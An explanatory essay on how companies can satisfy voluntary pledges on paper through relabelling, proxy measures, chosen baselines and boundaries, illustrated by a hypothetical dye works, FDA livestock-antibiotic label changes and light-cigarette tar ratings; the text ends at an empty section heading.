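# Meeting Voluntary Pledges by Redefinition, Offsets and Accounting Loopholes

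## What a voluntary pledge promises and how it can be met without change

A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise, not required by law, to limit a harm. Companies make such pledges alone, through trade associations, or at the request of a government that prefers not to legislate. The company or its association normally writes the terms and often also chooses who checks compliance. Whether the company keeps its pledge can matter a good deal, because regulators may accept the pledge in place of a rule and it may lead customers to pay more.

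Companies have made well-known voluntary pledges on tobacco, farming, climate and artificial intelligence. In 1970 the large American cigarette makers agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, to print tar and nicotine figures in their advertisements. In 2014 the companies that sold medically important antibiotics for American livestock agreed, at the request of the Food and Drug Administration, to remove growth promotion from the uses on their labels. Many large companies have promised "net zero" carbon emissions by a stated year, meaning they will cut most of their greenhouse gases and balance the rest. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below it.

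Critics in all four fields have argued that companies can keep to the words of a promise and leave much of the harm in place. Companies have responded, and some of their answers are good. Examining a simpler pledge first makes the dispute easier to follow.

### The parts of a pledge

Suppose a company's dye works puts 100 tonnes of chemical waste into a river each year, and in 2024 the company announces, "We will halve our plant's river pollution by 2030." Nearly everyone who reads the announcement will expect 50 tonnes in 2030. But the promise has six parts, and the company can alter any of them: the category of conduct it covers, the measure, the baseline, the boundary of what the company counts, the action it promises, and the verifier. In every version below, the river still receives 100 tonnes in 2030.

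The company can keep its promise by changing what it counts as pollution. It defines "pollution" as process waste, then reclassifies the rinse from the dye vats, 50 tonnes of the total, as "wash water". The rinse leaves by the same pipe as before, but process waste has fallen to 50 tonnes, as promised. This is relabelling, which means continuing the same conduct under a category that the pledge does not cover. The new name may be accurate, since the rinse does wash the vats.

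Tonnes of waste are awkward to measure day by day, so the company may prefer a proxy measure, a quantity that people measure because the harm itself is hard to measure. One obvious proxy is concentration. The works now releases its 100 tonnes in a million cubic metres of water a year, or 100 milligrams per litre. If it draws a second million cubic metres of clean water from the river and sends it through the same pipe, the concentration drops to 50 milligrams per litre, but the total is still 100 tonnes. Another possible proxy is waste per metre of cloth. A works that dyes 10 million metres a year releases 10 grams for each metre. If it improves its process until it releases 5 grams, and also doubles its output, the total again stays at 100 tonnes. This improvement is real, and the company could fairly add that a dirtier competitor might otherwise have dyed the extra cloth, but the fish downstream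 are no better off.

The baseline is the level of harm that the company assumes would occur without action, and measures its reductions against. Most readers will assume that this is the 2024 figure. The company might instead pick 2022, when a storage tank burst and the total was 200 tonnes. Or it might forecast that growing orders would have pushed the total to 200 tonnes by 2030, keep the total at 100, and report a reduction of half. That forecast is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened without the action, so nobody can observe whether it was right. If it was right, the company has prevented 100 tonnes of pollution. If it was too high, the company has prevented less, perhaps nothing, but still reports a reduction of half.

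The words "our plant's" limit the pledge to what the company owns. The company can therefore sell its bleaching shed, the source of 50 tonnes, to a contractor who goes on bleaching the same cloth in the same shed and discharging into the same river. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes a similar arrangement. When the British government proposed to levy value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to separate companies. The boilers stayed in the basement, but the new owner bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business, and sold back the hot water, on which no tax was due.

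The company can also reinterpret the action it pledged, taking "halve" to mean "install equipment able to halve". It buys a filter that could catch 50 tonnes a year, finds it expensive to run, and leaves it off. Or it pays a farm on another river not to spread 50 tonnes of slurry, and subtracts 50 from its own 100. If the farmer never intended to spread the slurry, the payment reduces pollution in neither river. Such a purchase lacks additionality, meaning that the reduction would have happened without the payment.

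A company can also meet its pledge by changing the verifier, the person or body that confirms that the pledge's terms have been met. In 2024 a laboratory sampled the water at the outfall. In 2029 the company replaces the laboratory with an accounting firm, which works from the company's records. According to the design manual, the settling ponds remove half of the waste that enters them, so the firm calculates that 50 tonnes are discharged for every 100 that enter. The ponds silted up years ago and remove nothing. Quite possibly without anyone having lied, the accountants confirm that the arithmetic is correct and sign.

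A company need not take so large a liberty with any one part. Several small ones add up to the same result:

| Line in the 2030 report | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Waste that actually enters the river | 100 |
| Less some vat rinse, now "wash water" | −10 |
| Less one bleaching line, now a contractor's | −15 |
| Less slurry that a distant farm did not spread | −10 |
| Pollution that the company reports | 65 |
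| Baseline, from a year with a minor spill | 130 |

Sixty-five tonnes is half of 130. Each line of the calculation has some defence, and a critic who challenges one deduction is disputing only 10 or 15 tonnes.

English hospitals made several such changes at once, though to meet a government target and not a voluntary pledge. The target was to see emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that hospitals kept patients in ambulances until staff could be sure of seeing them in time, so the clock started later. Hospitals also reclassified hallway trolleys as beds. During the measurement period they drafted in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere, according to *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, a piece from the Independent Social Research Foundation. The managers feared for their jobs, a harsher pressure than most voluntary pledges bring.

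### Paper compliance and its neighbours

Paper compliance means satisfying a pledge's stated terms while the harm the pledge was meant to reduce changes little. The definition does not depend on motive, and compliance of this kind is a matter of degree. If the dye works reports 50 tonnes but discharges 80, it has made 20 tonnes of the 50-tonne cut the public expected, and deciding whether that still counts as "little" requires judgement.

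People often run paper compliance together with other ways in which a pledge can disappoint, and the dye works can illustrate each of them.

A company may break its pledge openly. In 2030 the works discharges 95 tonnes, and the company publishes the figure and admits that it has missed its target. The river is nearly as dirty as it would be if the company had complied only on paper, but the failure is public, and a regulator that had been waiting on the pledge no longer has reason to wait.

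A company that publishes 50 tonnes when its own meter shows 100 is lying about its results, which is different from paper compliance. One honest employee or one independent sample can expose the false figure. With paper compliance there may be no false figure to expose, because the concentration did fall to 50 milligrams per litre.

A company can also drop the pledge. For example, a new owner might buy the works in 2027 and announce that the 2030 target no longer applies. The company may already have gained three years of goodwill from the pledge, but it does not claim to have met the target.

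Honest revision is the hardest to distinguish from paper compliance, because it also involves rewriting the terms. In an honest revision, a company changes a pledge's terms because the old ones tracked the harm badly, not because they had become costly. Suppose the company learns that 90 of its 100 tonnes are a fairly harmless salt and the other 10 are a copper compound that kills fish. It replaces the old target with a promise to halve the copper. Total tonnage may hardly change, and the category covered by the pledge shrinks from 100 tonnes to 10, as it would if the company were only relabelling, but the river improves. The two cases differ in the reason for the change and in the effect on the fish. Outsiders can seldom see the reason directly, but they can sometimes check the effect.

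### Three explanations of the gap

Scholars in several fields have tried to explain why formal success can occur without actual results. The best known of their ideas, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary economics. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart described the trouble that followed in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart 1984). The law holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Hennessy and Goodhart 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). At the dye works, for example, concentration was a fairly good guide to tonnage until there was a reason to dilute the waste.

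Hennessy and Goodhart also model this idea. People know that a formula will score them, and they can alter its inputs at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, each person alters an input by *w/c*, where *w* is the input's weight in the formula and *c* sets how costly it is to alter. Doubling *w* or halving *c* therefore doubles the distortion. A measure is most vulnerable when much depends on it and it is easy to manipulate. Concentration, for example, is easy to alter with a pump. A scorer who knows the costs can calculate the distortion and subtract it, but members of the public reading a company's figures rarely know them.

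Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does in practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their policies and programmes because the surrounding society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the policies work. Following the policies strictly would interfere with daily work, so organisations let the two drift apart and avoid inspections that would reveal the gap. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to go along with this. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting displays of confidence and good faith "in no way fraudulent", and thought that staff who take part in them also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. On that view, a largely ceremonial pledge might still do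 some good. Their paper is theoretical, though, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well overall.

In a later article, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential. Suppose a dye factory promises to filter its wastewater. If it buys a filter and never switches it on, practice has departed from policy. If it runs the filter every day but the filter catches only harmless salt, practice matches policy and the fish still die. An auditor who asks whether the factory did what it promised will find the first problem but not the second. For this reason, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to study the effects of companies' social and environmental programmes,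 not just whether companies carry them out.

A gap of this kind also doesn't prove that a firm planned it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without a plan. The silted ponds at the dye works could be either intentional or unplanned.

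Creative compliance, by contrast, is deliberate by definition. The legal sociologist Doreen McBarnet developed the term in studies of tax avoidance and, with Christopher Whelan, of creative accounting. She defines it as complying with the letter of the law while "totally undermining the policy behind the words". Her standard example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts, and treated a company as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. The parent and its bank therefore each took exactly half of the shares and appointed half of the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent won every vote without meeting either legal test, so the debts stayed out of its accounts.

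McBarnet found that such schemes work especially well where the rules are precise, because lawyers can see exactly how to stay on the right side of a threshold. Parliament responded to the orphan subsidiary in 1989 with a broader definition based on actual control. Pledges can also be worded broadly, but this works less well. A tax authority can argue in court that a scheme defeats the purpose of the law, whereas the company itself usually decides what a broadly worded pledge covers. Narrow wording is easier for outsiders to check, but also easier for the company to work around.

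## Growth promotion relabelled as disease prevention

In December 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of livestock antibiotics sold in the United States to remove growth-promotion claims from their labels within three years. It did so because heavy use of antibiotics on farms breeds bacteria that the same drugs no longer kill in people. Anyone could check the labels, and by January 2017 the companies had complied. Critics and companies have argued ever since over whether farmers went on to use much less of the drugs or bought them for another stated purpose, such as disease prevention.

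### One dose, two purposes

In the late 1940s researchers at Lederle Laboratories, an American drug company, wanted a cheap source of vitamin B12 for chicks. They tried the residue left over from making the antibiotic chlortetracycline, and the chicks grew faster than the vitamin could explain. Traces of the drug turned out to be responsible. Farmers were soon mixing small amounts of antibiotic into the feed of healthy chickens, pigs and cattle.

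Scientists still disagree about why low doses of antibiotics make animals grow faster. The most likely explanation is that gut bacteria consume part of the feed and mild infections use up the animal's energy. Low doses suppress some of those bacteria, which leaves more of the feed for growth. This fits two old observations, that the drugs do little for chicks raised without any microbes and that they do more in dirty sheds than in clean ones. If this explanation is right, growth promotion is partly the prevention of minor disease, and labels for weight gain and disease prevention may describe the same effect.

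Low doses also favour resistant bacteria. A few of the billions of bacteria in an animal will tolerate the drug, and a dose too weak to clear an infection still holds back their competitors. Over months of feeding, the resistant bacteria multiply for many generations, and treating a whole herd gives them many hosts. They can pass resistance genes to other kinds of bacteria, and they can reach people through meat, water and farm workers. The FDA was concerned about low doses, long periods and large numbers of animals, and these don't depend on whether the farmer uses the drug to promote growth or to prevent disease.

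### What the FDA asked for

In *New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (2013), commonly called Guidance 213, FDA asked drug makers to withdraw growth claims such as "increased rate of weight gain" for antibiotics that it classed as "medically important" and that farmers gave in feed or drinking water. It also asked them to end over-the-counter sales of these products, so that farmers would need a veterinarian's order for the remaining uses.

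The FDA could not enforce the guidance. It asked companies to state within three months whether they would take part, and said it would consider using its legal powers if there was too little progress after three years. Farmers had less choice, because federal law forbids them to give medicated feed for any purpose that is not on the label, even if a veterinarian approves. Once a company had withdrawn its growth claim for a drug, a farmer who mixed that drug into feed to fatten animals was breaking the law.

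That prohibition depends on purpose, however, and the FDA still allowed drugs to be used to treat, control and prevent disease, all of which it regarded as therapeutic. For prevention, it listed questions for veterinarians to weigh, including whether there is evidence that the drug works, whether the use targets a specific bacterium, and whether a reasonable alternative exists. It would not consider it judicious to dose apparently healthy animals if nothing suggested that they were at risk of a specific disease. Verification thus fell to the veterinarian, whom the farmer usually hires and pays.

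Critics noticed the problem immediately. *Gaps in FDA's Antibiotics Policy* (2014), by the American non-profit Pew Charitable Trusts, reviewed the labels of all 287 products that the guidance affected and compared the doses for growth promotion and disease prevention in the same species. It counted a full overlap when the whole range of prevention doses fell within the range of growth doses.

| What Pew found on the label | Products |
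|---|---|
| No overlap between growth and prevention doses | 144 |
| Full overlap, no limit on duration | 66 |
| Full overlap, with a limit on duration | 13 |
| Partial overlap | 4 |
| Claim to "maintain" weight gain during an illness | 26 |
| Product withdrawn from sale altogether | 34 |

For about half the products, there was no concern that growth promotion could continue as disease prevention, and manufacturers had withdrawn another 34. But with 66 products, nearly a quarter of the total, farmers could lawfully keep giving the growth-promotion dose indefinitely and call it prevention. The FDA ranked 29 of those 66 as critically important in human medicine and the other 37 as highly important.

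Some of the 26 "maintain" products were labelled for "maintenance of weight gains in the presence of respiratory disease". The FDA did not count this as growth promotion, so the wording could stay, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contains it.

Pew's review shows what the labels permitted. It counted products, not animals or kilograms, so a rarely bought drug counted the same as a best-seller. It also could not establish how many farmers would make use of the overlap.

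### One label before and after

Chlortetracycline shows how the change worked. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists the drug's approved uses before the companies acted, and a later text, the Code's *Section 558.128 Chlortetracycline*, lists them afterwards.

| Animal and dose | Approved purpose in 2014 | Approved purpose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cattle over 400 lb, 70 mg a day | Faster weight gain, better feed efficiency, fewer livers condemned for abscesses | Fewer livers condemned for abscesses |
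| Growing pigs, 10 to 50 g per ton of feed | Faster weight gain, better feed efficiency | None |
| Pigs, 50 to 100 g per ton | Fewer jowl abscesses | Fewer jowl abscesses |
| Chickens and turkeys, 10 to 50 g per ton | Faster weight gain, better feed efficiency | None |

For growing cattle, the company removed two of the label's three claims and kept the dose the same. A feedlot that had given its steers 70 milligrams a day to fatten them could keep giving them that dose for their livers, and presumably the steers would put on the same extra weight. The law now required a veterinarian's order, which lapses after six months at most and allows no refills. But cattle often spend less than six months in a feedlot, nothing stops the veterinarian from writing a new order, and the regulation sets no limit on how many days the drug can be given.

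Poultry farmers could not keep feeding chlortetracycline at the old growth dose. The lowest dose still on the label for chickens was 100 grams per ton, at least twice the old growth dose, and they could feed it for only 7 to 14 days. For pigs, the growth range had ended at 50 grams per ton and the abscess range began there, with no limit on duration, so a farmer at the top of the old range could carry on unchanged. One who had fed less would have had to raise the dose to stay within the label.

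### What happened to sales

Drug makers must report their sales to the FDA each year, which allows a rough test of how much relabelling took place. If farmers had moved all their growth promotion onto the surviving prevention labels, sales of medically important antibiotics should have stayed near their old level, but figures to 2023 show that they did not (FDA, 2024). The FDA's newest annual report shows a 16 per cent rise in 2024, to about 7.1 million kilograms.

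| Year | Medically important antibiotics sold for food animals (million kg) |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.5 |
| 2015 | 9.7 |
| 2016 | 8.4 |
| 2017 | 5.6 |
| 2018 | 6.0 |
| 2019 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | about 7.1 |

Sales fell by 43 per cent between 2015 and 2017, and most of the drop came in the year the label changes took effect. This is strong evidence against the most cynical prediction, that growth promotion would continue unchanged under the name of disease prevention. Much of it seems to have stopped, perhaps because over-the-counter sales ended or because many farmers had no other use for the drugs.

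Sales barely moved between 2018 and 2023, then jumped, and by 2024 they had reversed more than a third of the fall from 2015. The size of the remaining reduction depends on the baseline. The FDA compares 2024 with 2015, the peak year, and reports a fall of 27 per cent. Sales in 2024 were also about 15 per cent lower than in 2016, the last year before the new labels, but 28 per cent higher than in 2017. All three comparisons are valid, but the first on its own gives a more favourable impression than the three together.

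The change in sales also varied by animal. *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis of FDA data by the campaign group Farm Forward, found that antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55 per cent for chickens, 17 per cent for cattle and 13 per cent for pigs between 2016 and 2024, but rose by 14 per cent for turkeys. The fall in chickens cannot all be credited to the FDA, since large poultry companies were at the same time promising restaurants and supermarkets chicken raised with fewer antibiotics or none. Chickens also account for little of the total. *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), an analysis of the same data by the campaign group EWG, found that 84 per cent of the medically important antibiotics sold in 2024 were for pigs and cattle. Prevention labels with no time limit survived for chlortetracycline in these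 two species, where the reduction has been modest.

### What kilograms leave out

The important measure is how many bacteria are exposed to the drugs, at what dose and for how long, and sales are a proxy for it. The FDA cautions in its *Questions and Answers* that sales do not show how much of a drug farmers used or how they used it. A farmer may buy a drug and never use it, or use it the following year. The United States has no system for collecting nationally representative data on use.

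The annual reports classify drugs by the purposes on their labels and don't record why farmers used them. Once the companies removed their growth claims, the reports counted every kilogram of these drugs as therapeutic. Nobody can look up how much chlortetracycline farmers gave steers to protect their livers and how much to increase their weight.

Weight is also a poor measure of low-dose antibiotic use. To treat an 800-pound steer for pneumonia, the chlortetracycline label allows 10 milligrams per pound of body weight a day for up to five days, or 40 grams in total. Feeding the same steer 70 milligrams a day for 150 days, the kind of low, prolonged dosing that worries the FDA, takes only 10.5 grams. If a feedlot stopped low-dose feeding for all its cattle but then had to treat a little over a quarter of them for pneumonia, its purchases would not fall. It could also keep up the low doses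 and cut its purchases sharply by treating fewer sick animals. The 43 per cent fall is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it does not show that use fell where a reduction would do most good.

Changes in animal numbers explain little of the recent rise. EWG notes that American meat production grew by less than 1 per cent in 2024. Disease may explain more of it. The FDA points to an outbreak that year of avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus of poultry, and to continuing bird flu in poultry and dairy cattle. Antibiotics do not kill viruses, but farmers use them against the bacterial infections that follow, which may account for some of the increase in antibiotics for turkeys. Some of the overall rise may still be growth promotion under another name, though it would be unfair to attribute all of it to that.

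### The missing time limits

Guidance 213 called for a defined duration of use on any new therapeutic claim. Existing claims could stay unchanged. Many dated from decades when, according to the FDA, resistance was not yet a pressing concern and companies did not have to determine how long a product could be used.

In February 2026, more than eleven years after Pew's review, the FDA (2026) finalised Guidance 273, which asks companies to add duration limits to the labels of feed antibiotics that lack them. The FDA had identified more than 100 such drugs. This guidance is voluntary too, and the agency expects the changes to take about three years, so many labels may remain open-ended until 2029.

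The effect of the limits depends largely on how long they are. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Duration Limits for Medically Important Antimicrobials in Livestock* (2026), each label should give a typical range of days and a maximum, and the veterinarian may go up to the maximum. For treatment and control, the directions should refer to evidence of disease in the group. For prevention, the duration should match the period in which the animals are at risk. That is sensible for calves in the weeks after a long journey, but cattle on a grain-rich diet are at risk of liver abscesses for as long as they eat it, so a company could argue that the period of risk is the whole stay in the feedlot. The company has to justify its proposal with scientific evidence, and the FDA may not accept this argument.

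*Petition urges FDA to end routine antibiotic use on farms*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a June 2026 petition from a coalition of 65 groups. They asked the FDA to withdraw approval for giving medically important antibiotics in feed and water where no animal has a diagnosed illness. They also want a ban on dosing whole groups of animals for more than 21 days in many situations. An earlier coalition petitioned against preventive use in 2016. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Food and Drug Administration*, an account by Public Citizen, one of the petitioners, records that the FDA refused five years later, while broadly accepting that antibiotic use can contribute to resistance.

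### The case for prevention

The industry has a reasonable case that "prevention" was more than a convenient word. A farmer with 20,000 chickens in one shed cannot examine and dose them one by one, and by the time some are visibly ill the infection may have reached most of the rest. Waiting to treat them can mean more deaths, more suffering and, as the steer's 40 grams suggest, more antibiotic.

The FDA accepts much of this argument. Its examples of judicious prevention include cattle stressed by transport and broiler chickens at risk of necrotic enteritis, a bacterial gut disease that can accompany a common parasite. Liver abscesses are also a real disease, and weight gain does not show that the farmer's purpose was false. According to the trade publication Poultry Health Today, the agency considers that better growth may be a secondary benefit of keeping birds healthy, but objects to using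 the drugs solely for that benefit.

The drug makers can also point out that they gave up a legal market for growth promotion, and sales in 2017 suggest that it was large. Their trade body, the Animal Health Institute, states in *Animal Health Industry Working with FDA on Judicious Use of Antibiotics* that antibiotics in feed and water made up over 90 per cent of use, and that all the medically important ones now need a veterinarian's involvement.

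The case for preventive use is weakest on whether the drugs are needed. Pew observed that the FDA had approved many of them decades earlier, and that little or no evidence published since then showed that the preventive doses kept animals from developing infections. Some of the disease also comes from crowding, early weaning and rich diets, so a drug that prevents it makes it cheaper to keep farming that way. A government survey cited in the June petition found that more than half of American feedlots, including over 30 per cent of the largest, used no antibiotics in feed (Wallace, 2026, *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use*). The petitioners take this as proof that farmers can manage without them. It is also evidence that many farmers did not use the drugs even though the labels allowed it. But the largest feedlots hold a great many cattle, and up to 70 per cent of these feedlots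 did use antibiotics in feed.

Some preventive use is real disease prevention, some is growth promotion under a new name, and some is probably both. Whatever the motive, compliance for chickens went beyond paperwork, and the harm there seems to have fallen considerably, but it has not changed for steers given 70 milligrams of antibiotics a day.

### Drugs outside the category

Guidance 213 covered only the antibiotics that the FDA considered medically important, which in 2013 meant seven classes, including penicillins, tetracyclines and macrolides. Makers of other antibiotics could keep their growth claims. CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024) puts the medically important share of 2023 sales at 56 per cent, so the figures above exclude the other 44 per cent.

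The boundary makes sense for ionophores, the main excluded group, because the harm in question is the loss of drugs that people need, and doctors do not prescribe ionophores because they are too toxic for people. Other exclusions are harder to defend. Bacitracin is an ingredient of common wound ointments, and the World Health Organization includes it among medically important drugs, but it was not on the FDA's list. Carbadox, a pig drug, was also not on the list, and in 2014 its approved uses included faster weight gain. Its critics mostly object that it is carcinogenic, as the title of Food Safety Magazine's *Stakeholders Urge FDA to Immediately Withdraw Approvals for Carcinogenic Swine Feed Additive* (2025) shows.

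The guidance removed growth claims from certain drugs, but not from every feed that contains them. A pig farmer can still buy feed that contains chlortetracycline and bacitracin, with a label that lists both treatment of bacterial disease and "increased rate of weight gain and improved feed efficiency". The growth claim belongs to the bacitracin. Several cattle feeds pair chlortetracycline with an ionophore in the same way. Most of these combinations limit the chlortetracycline to 5 or 14 days, so they are poorly suited to resuming continuous growth promotion.

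Food companies have since adopted the same boundary for their own promises. Tyson Foods in 2023 and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A in 2024 announced that they were moving from chicken raised without any antibiotics to chicken raised without antibiotics important to human medicine. The new standard allows ionophores, which mainly protect birds from a parasite, so the change may do little harm to human health. Both companies disclosed the change, but shoppers who do not follow the distinction may still believe they are buying the same product as before.

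### Where Europe draws the line

The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters from 2006. Regulation 2019/6, which has applied since January 2022, distinguishes uses that the FDA groups together as therapeutic. It defines prophylaxis as giving a medicine to an animal or group to prevent disease, before any clinical signs appear. Metaphylaxis is giving a medicine to a group after some of its animals have been diagnosed, to treat the sick ones and stop the disease spreading to those in close contact with them.

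Under the EU regulation, farmers may use antibiotics for prophylaxis only in exceptional cases and only in individual animals, but they may use them for metaphylaxis when the risk of spread is high and no suitable alternative exists. The regulation also forbids routine use and use to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry, and a companion regulation on medicated feed bans antibiotic prophylaxis through feed. An EU farmer therefore could not lawfully give each steer in a healthy pen 70 milligrams of chlortetracycline a day to protect its liver.

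This closes the route that the American labels left open, but a determined farmer might find another through the diagnosis. The definition of metaphylaxis sets no minimum share of sick animals. If a few piglets in every batch develop diarrhoea after weaning, a veterinarian willing to find the other conditions met can medicate every batch, and none of the treatment will officially count as preventive. European sales figures record the kilograms sold but not their purpose, so they would not reveal such a shift. The overall trend doesn't help much either, because sales roughly halved between 2011 and 2022 and most of that fall came before the regulation applied.

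Better evidence of the risk comes from the Netherlands. As the Dutch phased out growth promoters ahead of the 2006 ban, sales of antibiotics for treatment rose and largely offset the decline. Some of the increase may have gone to animals that fell ill without the growth promoters, and some was probably continued growth promotion on a veterinarian's prescription. Total sales fell by more than half only after the government set reduction targets and the livestock sectors began to record each farm's use and compare it with other farms' use. Every dose counted towards a farm's total, whatever purpose the veterinarian had recorded.

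## Light cigarettes and the smoking-machine test

American cigarette makers kept their promise to publish tar figures in their advertisements, and they accurately reported the results of a repeatable laboratory test. The sales-weighted average fell by 44 per cent between 1968 and 1997, but smokers took in far more tar than the figures suggested because hardly anyone smokes the way the test machine does.

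In 1970, five leading cigarette companies agreed to print tar figures from the smoking-machine test voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shelved a rule it had just proposed that would have made printing them compulsory, as the American judge Robert Bork recounted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (1985). None of the companies promised to sell a cigarette that gave smokers less tar. But the figures mattered to customers only because a low one suggested a less harmful cigarette, and the companies spent heavily on advertising low figures.

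### How the machine smokes

The FTC opened its testing laboratory in 1967. According to Harold Pillsbury's *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method*, a buyer collected two packs of each variety in each of 50 places around the country. After at least a day at a fixed temperature and humidity, the cigarettes went into a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. The machine stopped when the butt was 23 millimetres long, or 3 millimetres longer than the overwrap (the paper band around the filter), whichever was longer. A pad caught the particles in the smoke. Technicians weighed the pad, subtracted the water and nicotine, and called the rest tar. The rating was the average for 100 cigarettes.

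Pillsbury once asked C. L. Ogg, the government chemist whose published method the FTC adopted, how he had chosen these settings. Ogg had watched people smoke in offices and on trains, sometimes timing them with a stopwatch. One man took a single puff and forgot his cigarette, while another puffed constantly during an argument. Ogg decided there was no average smoker and picked values that seemed reasonable. Researchers at the American Tobacco Company had used the same puff settings in 1936, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size, so one fixed way of smoking would have compared them fairly. The FTC acknowledged in 1967 that no test could precisely duplicate human smoking.

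The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran the smoking machines itself for about twenty years. Its *Report of "Tar," Nicotine, and Carbon Monoxide* for 1994 states that the agency decided in early 1987 to close its laboratory, and that the 1994 results came from the manufacturers. By then the industry's own Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory was running the tests. This change probably mattered less than it might seem, because a company that can design a cigarette to score low has little reason to falsify the score.

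### Designing a low reading

*Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001), a chapter of a review by the US National Cancer Institute, explains how companies lowered the tar readings. One way is to reduce the number of puffs the machine takes. The machine puffs once a minute, so it takes one fewer puff if chemically treated paper makes the cigarette burn out a minute sooner, and the last puffs carry the most tar. Using less tobacco also shortens the burn. Twelve leading Canadian brands went from 9.8 machine puffs per cigarette in 1969 to 8.8 in 1974, while their tar reading fell from 22 to 19 milligrams. A longer overwrap has a similar effect because the machine must stop 3 millimetres short of it, but a smoker can still burn some tobacco underneath.

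The more important approach is to dilute each puff, much as the dye works diluted its waste. Manufacturers perforate the filter with one or more rings of tiny holes, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. When the machine draws, fresh air enters through the holes and makes up part of the 35 mL puff. Among 32 American brands, the share of air ranged from zero to 83 per cent.

A cigarette can get a low machine rating without much change to its tobacco. Some brands rated at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams in their tobacco, compared with an average of 10.2 for American brands in general. In Canada, a Player's Extra Light contained 18.3 milligrams and a Player's Full Flavour only 8.0. Chemists had discussed most of these techniques openly in books and journals, but most smokers did not know that their brand had holes in its filter.

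### How smokers make up the difference

Smokers want nicotine. When a cigarette supplies less of it in each puff, many of them take bigger puffs, puff more often or cover some of the holes, usually without realising it. Researchers call this compensation. Suppose that a cigarette's filter lets in enough air to make up half of every puff, and compare the machine with a person who smokes the same cigarette rather harder and covers half the holes:

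| | Machine | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puffs | 10 | 14 |
| Volume of each puff | 35 mL | 50 mL |
| Total volume drawn | 350 mL | 700 mL |
| Share of it that is air from the holes | 50% | 25% |
| Undiluted smoke | 175 mL | 525 mL |

The smoker gets three times as much smoke from the ventilated cigarette as the machine does, 525 mL compared with 175 mL. From a cigarette with no holes, the machine would draw 350 mL, and a smoker who took 12 puffs of 44 mL would get 528 mL. The ventilated cigarette has half the rating of the other, but the two smokers inhale practically the same amount of smoke.

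There is good evidence that smokers take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine. Across 32 studies that Kozlowski and his co-authors cite, smokers waited an average of 34 seconds between puffs, compared with the machine's 58, and drew an average of 43 mL per puff. In one experiment, people drew about 48 mL from a low-nicotine cigarette and 36 or 37 mL from stronger ones. Larger puffs take little extra effort on a ventilated cigarette because the holes reduce the resistance to suction, and the added air makes the smoke less harsh.

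Smokers can quite easily compensate in full for the air in an ordinary light cigarette by taking larger puffs, but this is very hard with the most heavily ventilated ones. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air, a puff of volume *V* contains *V*(1 − *d*) of smoke. To get the full volume *V* of smoke, the smoker must draw *V*/(1 − *d*), an increase of *d*/(1 − *d*). In Marlboro Light, the best-selling brand, air made up 23 per cent of the puff, so an increase of 30 per cent was enough, from 35 mL to about 45. With 40 per cent air, the smoker needs 58 mL. A Carlton, at 83 per cent, requires 206 mL, which few people would manage.

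The evidence on covered holes is more mixed. Independent researchers inferred from the pattern of tar stains on discarded butts that smokers had covered at least some holes on 58 per cent of a sample of ultra-lights and 53 per cent of a sample of lights. Industry scientists tested 900 British butts for traces of saliva and found coverage on only 15 per cent, although their method misses holes covered by dry fingers. Estimates of how much covering matters also differ. In one study, taping over half the holes raised the tar reading by 38 per cent for light cigarettes and by 160 per cent for those rated at 1 or 2 milligrams. An industry study of a light cigarette found a rise of only 9 per cent.

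When people rather than machines smoked the cigarettes, covering the holes of a Marlboro Light did not change how much carbon monoxide they took in, but covering those of a Carlton raised it by 239 per cent. The third column of the table therefore probably exaggerates the effect of covering the holes on a typical light cigarette, though a smoker would get the same result by taking slightly bigger puffs.

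### Nicotine intake and lung cancer

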